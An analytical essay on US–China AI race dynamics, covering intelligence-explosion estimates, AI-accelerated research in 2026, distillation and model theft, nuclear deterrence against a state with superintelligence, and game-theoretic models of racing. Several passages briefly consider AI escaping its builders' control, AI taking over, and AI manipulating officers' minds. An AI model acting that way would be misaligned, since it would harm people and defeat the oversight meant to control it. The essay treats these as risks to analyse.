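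*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research. More capable AI can do more of the tasks involved, while more efficient AI supplies more labour from the same chips. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the paper's simulations, so it is probably the limiting factor. Its estimate is just above the threshold of 1, and the interval includes both progress that fizzles out and runaway progress. Better data may not settle the matter. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later returns may differ.

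The equation also holds computing power fixed, which matters when two states have different amounts of it. AIs doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones. If λ were 0.5, a state with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would improve its software a quarter as fast, even if both started with the same AI.

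The two states would then be on different curves, and the lead in time would grow as well. Suppose both start at 0.1 in the *x*² example, but the poorer one improves at half the speed. The richer state reaches a capability of 1 after nine years and the poorer one after eighteen. This argument for a growing lead is stronger than the argument that the best AI improves AI fastest, but it depends on which state has more chips. A state with slightly worse AI and far more computing power could overtake the leader.

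*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names François Chollet, an AI researcher, among the critics who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent AI from quickly passing beyond human control. One constraint is that each loop of AI improving AI takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, and it ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for a better training run, to decades for a new way of printing chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones keep up.

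Ord proves that capability cannot go to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. But even if capability stays finite, the leader's relative advantage in a race widens under any growth faster than exponential. Ord finds it plausible that automation will push AI from its present exponential growth to a much faster exponential, which later flattens out. If a trailing state is six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and stays there, the ratio rises to 2⁶, or 64. It falls back towards 1 as both states approach the ceiling. The claim that the margin can only grow is therefore false for this path as a whole, though a leader might do a great deal in the months when its advantage is greatest.

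Estimates of the speed-up are smaller than that. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a substantial but bounded acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports Tom Davidson's view that full automation would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and possibly ten. At those speeds, a six-month lead would be worth 18 months or five years of progress at the old pace.

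AI can also speed up its own development by improving hardware. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe one explosion in which AI improves only software, a second in which it also improves chip technology, and a third, "full-stack" explosion in which AI and robots also build the chips and everything needed to make them. The second and third could happen even if software progress levels off. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs only existing data centres, and a full-stack explosion to spread power across many countries and industries. China's manufacturing strength would matter much more in a full-stack explosion, and a trailing state would have longer to respond because factories take time to build.

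### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration") gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

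DeepMind also tracks progress with an index built from 92 tests. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a speed-up of about that size. The company's newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

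Six weeks later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) says that in parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, train small trial models and evaluate the results themselves, and that AI agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini. No automatic process yet produces the next Gemini from start to finish.

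Kavukcuoglu's remarks can be reconciled with the October report, because he was talking partly about newer models and because AI can do much useful work without making the whole laboratory measurably faster. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) ("AI self-improvement drives a leap in Gemini's abilities") notes that he gave no figure for the effect. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* ("Gemini 4 has made a huge leap in quality"), he also credited investments that DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. Google had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, since fears about its AI spending had recently cut its parent company's market value by half a trillion dollars in a day.

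The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the change. AP reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But the finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

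OpenAI's progress also sped up sharply in 2026 on its main measure, which is how well a model predicts text after its initial training, called pretraining. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could set off an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. An earlier acceleration did not need automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

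These findings compare each company with its own past, so they don't show whether one company is pulling away from another. Google's recovery fits poorly with the race model. Xataka recounts that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had all but dismissed Gemini in August, yet by late November Google's models were again competing at the top of industry benchmarks. METR found Anthropic moving at double speed during those same months, but even with AI speeding up its research, Anthropic did not pull away from Google. However, Google is an unusually rich rival, with its own chips and about $205 billion to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, and a few months is a short test.

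In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit") reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining score but rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were also nearly identical in pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on the index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

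A software loop would need large gains from software, but the figures do not show whether people or AI found the improvements. Such gains can also help either the leader or its rivals. An American laboratory cannot easily keep others from using an algorithm once they know about it, and methods that need few chips especially help a rival that is short of them. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which favours the United States.

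### How a trailing state catches up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind the leader. These laboratories can read published research, hear about promising techniques from people who move between companies, and wait a few months to buy training data at a fraction of its original price. They can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Spies may steal research secrets or model weights.

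IFP has tried to measure the effect of distillation. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI has observed. The estimate rests on little evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of following together narrow the gap slightly more, and that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without them.

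Copying can hold a lead steady. In a simple example, with capability measured in months of progress at the leader's present pace, the leader gains one month every month, the trailing state gains half a month by its own work, and copying closes a fourteenth of the remaining gap. The gap settles at seven months, because copying then adds the half month that the trailing state lacks. This happens whether the gap starts at two months or twenty, since a bigger gap leaves more to copy.

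If the leader's research then doubles in speed and nothing else changes, the gap settles at 21 months of progress at the leader's old pace, which the leader now covers in ten and a half months. If the trailing state's own research also doubles in speed, the gap settles at 14 months of progress at the old pace, and the trailing state is again seven months behind. The gap grows without end only if the leader keeps accelerating or copying stops working. These numbers are invented, but the argument that the best AI improves fastest leaves out copying.

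American laboratories are trying to stop others from copying their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for users who seem to be harvesting answers. Early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect from Anthropic by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%. Yet ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. And when a model writes software, its code and actions remain visible, so another laboratory can test whether the code works and train on it.

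Anthropic says Chinese companies have concentrated on this kind of work. In September, it disclosed a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. AI research is mostly software work, so a trailing state would also need these skills to start its own research loop.

A leader could cut off distillation more thoroughly by keeping its best AI inside the laboratory and using it only for research. The trailing state would then have only older models to learn from. Companies that depend on selling access to their models would lose revenue, but a government racing for ASI might not care. Anthropic already withholds some knowledge about how it works. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed details from METR's report partly because they risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic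 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its pretraining figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki accepts that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Secrecy within the laboratory would not protect the leader from theft. In the *x*² example, a trailing state that steals the leader's weights after 9.9 years jumps from a capability of 0.9 to 10, matching the leader and erasing the largest advantage the leader has ever had. The two states then stay level if they have equal computing power, but a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can run only a sixteenth as many artificial researchers and starts to fall behind again.

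### The gap in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for cybersecurity. Raschka used general benchmarks and Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity, so the difference does not necessarily mean that China caught up between October and December. Cybersecurity also matters more to armed forces than most of what general benchmarks cover.

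Both figures concern publicly available models. American laboratories often withhold their strongest models for months, whereas Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which raises Epoch AI's average from seven months to about nine. The correction would be larger if laboratories began to hold back the models that do their research. Open weights also affect the race because anyone with enough chips can run and modify them, including a third country that has never trained a leading model.

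A lag of a few months is evidence against the leader already being too far ahead to catch. It is weak evidence about whether the lead in capability is growing, because the amount of progress made in a month changes. If American progress overall has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, three months now bring as much progress as six months did at last year's pace. A country whose lag fell from six months to three during that acceleration would still be just as far behind in capability.

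## When a lead in AI becomes decisive power over other states

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the leader pulls further ahead until its AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage over all other actors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this definition and question whether better AI would give a country that much power. They add that without such an advantage, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist the winner together and might eventually catch up.

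The definition is very hard to meet. Economic and military superiority are not decisive while the weaker side can still destroy some of the stronger side's cities. The political scientist James Fearon uses the example of North Korea in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, yet it can neither invade North Korea safely nor make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

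A temporary monopoly is not decisive either. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but at first it had few. The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and it ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb the following year. To make the monopoly decisive, the United States would have needed both the means and the will to stop every other country from building the bomb.

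A leader in AI must meet five conditions to reach Bostrom's standard. Its AI must be better than its rivals' by a large enough margin. The leader must turn that AI into working weapons or cyber capabilities, then produce and deploy them at scale. It must prevent nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating. Finally, it must be willing to use its advantage, or at least threaten to.

### From better AI to stronger armed forces

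Nobody knows how large a lead in AI has to be to give a state decisive power over others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it need not dominate one at level 29.

Small differences could still matter suddenly in some tasks. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of planning. Some military operations contain traps, which are moves that look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose a new supply route becomes a liability after twelve decisions. A planner that can look only ten or eleven decisions ahead would fall into the trap, but one that can look twelve ahead would avoid it and could save an army.

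Fearon doubts that war is this predictable, even for superintelligent AI. If a general chooses between several lines of attack by tossing coins in private, no AI can know the choice until the order goes out. War is also too complicated for any AI to gather enough information to foresee its outcome. These limits don't rule out military superiority, since a side that plans better on average will win more often. They matter more against nuclear weapons, because an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success.

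AI could also produce new weapons by speeding up science. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of advances. The United States is building twelve new missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first went on patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and in February 2026 they found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. A sensor also has to work at sea, where testing takes time.

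A state also needs factories to make weapons. Sytsma (2026) estimates in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Armed forces must then learn to use what the factories make. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that this matters more than the technology itself, because technology is no use to a military that cannot absorb it.

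These delays can cancel a lead. Suppose the leader designs a new weapon seven months before its rival but needs 36 months to build the factories and train the crews. If the rival needs only 24 months, it has the weapon in service after 31 months, five months before the leader. China's strength in manufacturing makes this a real possibility if the United States leads in AI. But AI may shorten the delays by designing factories and running robots, and a lead of several years would be longer than most of them.

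Cyber power depends very little on factories. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if its AI could find every intrusion into its own systems and disable a rival's command networks. But if both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can be sure its own will work, which may discourage both from starting complicated operations.

Even a state well short of a decisive advantage could win limited wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory in the same way. Against a nuclear power, he thinks it could take only territory that the other government would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

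### The obstacle of nuclear retaliation

Fearon argues that even a state with ASI would find it extremely hard to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its armed forces, and so ultimately on its population, economy and allies. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its survival will probably bid more than one that wants to dominate it.

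To avoid nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy or disable its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or build an almost perfect defence against them.

States rely on submarines and mobile launchers for retaliation because they are hard to find. AI might locate them by combining data from many sensors. Fearon replies that thousands of machines and people would all have to perform as planned, in an operation the attacker could never rehearse against the real target. The defender can also add decoys and find new hiding places. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer, however good, could combine the sensor data well enough. Computers can often find good answers to problems they cannot solve perfectly, but a good answer may not be enough here. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99%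 chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance for each. In practice the chances would not be independent, because an attacker that is wrong about where submarines hide could miss all of them.

Fearon considers missile defence even less promising. The attacker can fire more missiles, mix in decoys and use missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no such shield would stop.

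If AI could instead disable the systems that carry launch orders, the attacker might not have to find the weapons first. Fearon proposes cutting those systems off from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. A random code used only once contains no pattern to break, even if code-breaking improves, which Pruet and colleagues list among the advances that could upset deterrence. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. It is less certain that states will isolate these systems. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes nuclear command systems as increasingly integrated with AI, which makes them harder to isolate.

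Fearon makes one large exception for AI that could control the minds of leaders or of the officers who launch the weapons, and does not know what anyone could do about it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. But stopping a whole chain of command from retaliating would take much more than winning arguments.

The usual objection to Fearon is that people cannot judge what a far superior intelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues argue that speculating about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a good reason not to be certain that countermeasures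 would work, but it is not evidence that they would fail. Fearon adds that if ASI may do anything that physics allows, no defensive policy makes sense, and neither does racing, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because the countermeasures work only if the trailing state learns of the danger and responds fast enough. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside data centres, where outsiders can see very little. Fearon himself writes that the speed and effectiveness of the response would depend on politics and organisation. A government can add decoys and disperse its bombers fairly quickly, but developing a new class of submarine takes many years. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest when a state with an early ASI faces an alert nuclear power, and it weakens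 the longer the leader's research advances undetected.

AI could also weaken deterrence without ending it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that nuclear powers may move closer to hair-trigger alert if nuclear weapons become easier to locate, or if governments merely believe they have. The state leading in AI would then have a somewhat better first strike, though still one too unreliable to use safely, and its opponent would be more nervous.

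### Whether the leader would use its advantage

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the chance of disarming the enemy, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage if the strike fails and *I* the fixed cost of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

so *V* must be at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is negligible and π is 37%, as in the example of the 100 weapons, winning must be worth about 1.7 times as much as the damage from a failed strike. If π is 99%, it need be worth only about 1% as much. The leader's willingness thus depends heavily on a probability that, as Fearon points out, nobody can test. The formula also treats failure as all or nothing, although a strike that missed one weapon would do far less harm to the attacker than one that missed fifty.

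The paper then argues that fear of retaliation plays no such part in a race to AGI. It assumes that the first state to control AGI will dominate its rival in every domain, leaving the rival unable to strike back. Fearon disputes this assumption. If he is right, *D* still matters, and the leader has the same reason for caution that nuclear powers have now.

IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost certain to get what it wants, from an "overwhelming" one, with which success requires almost no sacrifice. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth and reduce its trade. It might also fear that a few Chinese warheads would survive an attack. But if the trailing state is catching up, a leader that waits may lose its chance to use its advantage, as the United States did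 when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then keep accelerating, although most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up much.

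Forethought models output with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², in which bigger economies grow faster. This kind of growth can widen a lead in AI. Suppose a bloc has 60% of world output and the remaining countries trade freely with one another. Halfway to the date when the bloc's modelled output becomes infinite, its share is 67%. The share rises to 86% at 90% of the way and 98% at 99% of the way.

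A country that starts with less than half of world output would lose ground, because the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. But Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output.

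No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. In Forethought's example, every country's output falls to a third for a time. A leader might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year. Forethought is more worried that others would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would make money by helping foreign factories build better machines and robots. To stay ahead, the US government would have to block much of this trade against the wishes of its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This seems most likely to happen through a group of allies restricting access to AI.

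One economy's lead over another can keep growing even without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma simulates a leader and a follower whose gaps in technology and in the use of AI affect each other. Better AI leads to wider use, and companies learn from wider use how to make better AI. In one example, each gap would shrink at a rate of 20% a year by itself, but each also adds 0.9 times its own size to the other per year. If the gaps are equal and there are enough chips, both therefore grow at a rate of 70% a year. Sytsma calls such a self-reinforcing lead a decisive economic advantage. In other simulations, the follower copies the leader fast enough to catch up, so the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AGI. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control.

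Neither model shows that a richer state could overcome nuclear retaliation. Forethought sets aside the possibility of military intervention, and Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention. American output is already hundreds of times North Korea's, but invading North Korea would still be dangerous. A nuclear power left with 1% of world output could probably still protect its territory and government, but it would have little influence beyond its borders. The leader would have an unprecedented economic advantage and might claim most of the resources in space, but it would not necessarily be able to dictate to every other state.

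### Could anyone keep a large enough lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing assume, partly because a trailing state can copy or steal the leader's models. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can withstand the best-equipped state attackers. A rival that expects to lose may also resort to sabotage or military attack.

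The best reply on theft comes from a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Once AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, so foreign spies have nobody to recruit. The leader's better AI should also be good at defending its computers. Leaks would then stop just as the leader's research sped up. This is plausible for secrets that never leave the data centre, provided the AI systems stay loyal. But these protections don't cover products the leader sells or weapons it deploys, and they come too late if the rival has already stolen a model that can do its own research.

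Supporters of racing can also reply that an intelligence explosion would create a huge lead before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that if the leader lost control of its AI, no human group would hold the decisive advantage. This is a good reason for the leader not to hurry, but it would not reassure the trailing state, which could end up under the power of either the leader or the leader's AI.

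Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then express their doubts as payoffs. A state gets 3 if neither side races, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Supporters of racing would give 4 to a state that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 3, because racing alone may not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and restraint is worth 3*p*, so racing is better unless *p* is exactly 1. If racing alone were worth only 2, restraint would be better whenever *p* was above one half. Mild doubt about dominance is therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their other argument, that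 a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

### One winner or a balance

If a state did get through all five steps, its dominance could be permanent. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a nuclear power that builds ASI in secret and can then demand anything of other countries. In another version, rivals discover the project, but the state placates them with token concessions until it finishes. The post calls it implausible that several states would hold a decisive advantage one after another without any of them using it to entrench itself.

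A winner could restrain itself. In one of the post's stories, a government with a decisive advantage gives up that advantage and uses its ASI to give all people a roughly equal say in the future. But nobody could hold the winner to a promise made beforehand, and smaller states would have no recourse if it broke one. IAPS suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. It doubts that a government would accept such a strict limit on itself, though, and a rival would have to be able to check that the safeguard was real.

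The alternative is a balance, which the post defines as no state holding a decisive advantage before the end of the century. The author thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for dominance, and that otherwise it will aim for a balance. He or she estimates that an attempt at dominance would avoid catastrophe one time in four, and an attempt at balance three times in four. This gives about a 17% chance of a single dominant state, 25% of a balance and 58% of an existential catastrophe, mostly through AI taking over. The inputs are one person's guesses, and the results are sensitive to them. If half of the attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe, the chance of a single dominant state would double to 33% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 42%.

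The 25% estimate is probably too high for a world without international coordination. The post's examples of a balance all involve a joint ASI project or a treaty, except the one in which the winner gives up its power. None describes the balance that follows from Fearon's argument, in which nuclear deterrence keeps working without an agreement between states. That balance would keep the superpowers from conquering each other, but it would not stop either from building an AI it could not control.

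## Why states race: prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

Even if nuclear deterrence keeps the superpowers from conquering each other, each still has to decide whether to build ASI. Whether they can hold back without a treaty depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need penalties to hold back, while in a trust dilemma, reliable information about the rival may be enough.

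Some models assume conditions that guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses to make its AI safer while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. The paper counts only relative capability, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than AI with the wrong goals. But a state that cares only about relative capability would be in a prisoner's dilemma with almost any weapon, and the case is harder when the state also fears its own AI.

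### RAND's two countries

Abraham and colleagues model two equal countries that each choose between baseline and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, which is normally smaller but still positive because AGI eventually spreads to it. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*, below 50%. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers misuse of AGI, loss of control and great-power war.

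When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings on the cost. It pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost either way, so a country always does better by accelerating too, which raises its chance from *x* back to 0.5. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds. If *c* exceeds the left side, the game is what the RAND paper calls a coordination game, which here amounts to a trust dilemma.

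If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a cost below 16 and a cost above it.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| The country accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |

With a cost of 10, a country does best by accelerating alone, and both accelerate and get 50 points instead of the 60 they would get from mutual restraint. With a cost of 20, mutual restraint is the best outcome. Even then, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too, because holding back loses it 16 points if the rival accelerates and gains it only 4 if the rival also holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, 11% is enough. The term "trust dilemma" therefore covers cases where restraint is easy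 and cases where it is nearly hopeless.

### Playing more than once

Governments can change course while AGI is still years away, so Abraham and colleagues also repeat the game. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect returns from the AI they already have. Call these returns *g* for each country if both keep to the baseline, *h* for each if both accelerate, and *f* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to commit to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

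((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *g* − *f*

In a prisoner's dilemma the left side is positive, so restraint has to bring better returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. That seems doubtful for companies that depend on selling the newest models.

Restraint is easier if countries can react to each other. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This is stable when

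*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*g* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*f* − *h*)

If the interim returns are all the same, the condition simplifies to *c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The example with a cost of 10 was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, but in the repeated game restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 10/16, or 62.5%. This is because a state that cheats has better odds of being first for only one round, after which its rival races too.

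A round in this game is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI is ten years away and cheating would come to light within months, the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is small and restraint is stable. As AGI gets closer, or as secret work gets harder to spot, that chance rises and the threat of retaliation deters less. Restraint also requires that neither country know which round will be the last. If both knew, each would accelerate in that round and, reasoning backwards, in every earlier round too.

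Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to more actors.

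Repeated play lets countries punish cheating, but it can also let one country build on an early advantage. Abraham and her co-authors leave out the second effect, because the two countries in their model start every round as equals. If AI speeds up AI research and the leader's margin grows, their model overstates the chance of cooperation.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman examine what else follows from the premises of people who want the United States to race to build ASI. They do not estimate how dangerous ASI is.

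1. ASI gives the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. Military power must then jump very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it, and ASI must also be able to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. States understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They want to avoid domination by others and do not seek to expand.
3. A rival must therefore see an ASI project as a threat to its existence, which gives it a reason to attack.
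4. An AI that could defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous to the state that built it if it escaped control. The sudden progress that creates the advantage also leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a race takes researchers and money away from that work.
5. The few people in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions.
6. A state that wants above all to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds ASI, and should race only if it expects its rival to.

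This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because ASI would be all-powerful, since the danger grows with that power. Doubting that ASI would be so powerful also weakens the case for racing, because there would be less to gain by winning.

The sixth step is less secure, because it depends on how large the dangers are. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is 90% sure that it can control ASI, sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States abstains, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and abstaining a 20% chance, so the United States builds. It would abstain only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not go ahead. Adding the dangers of war and of a coup at home lowers this threshold. If they raise the total risk of building from 10% to 30%, the United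 States would abstain if it were more than 70% sure.

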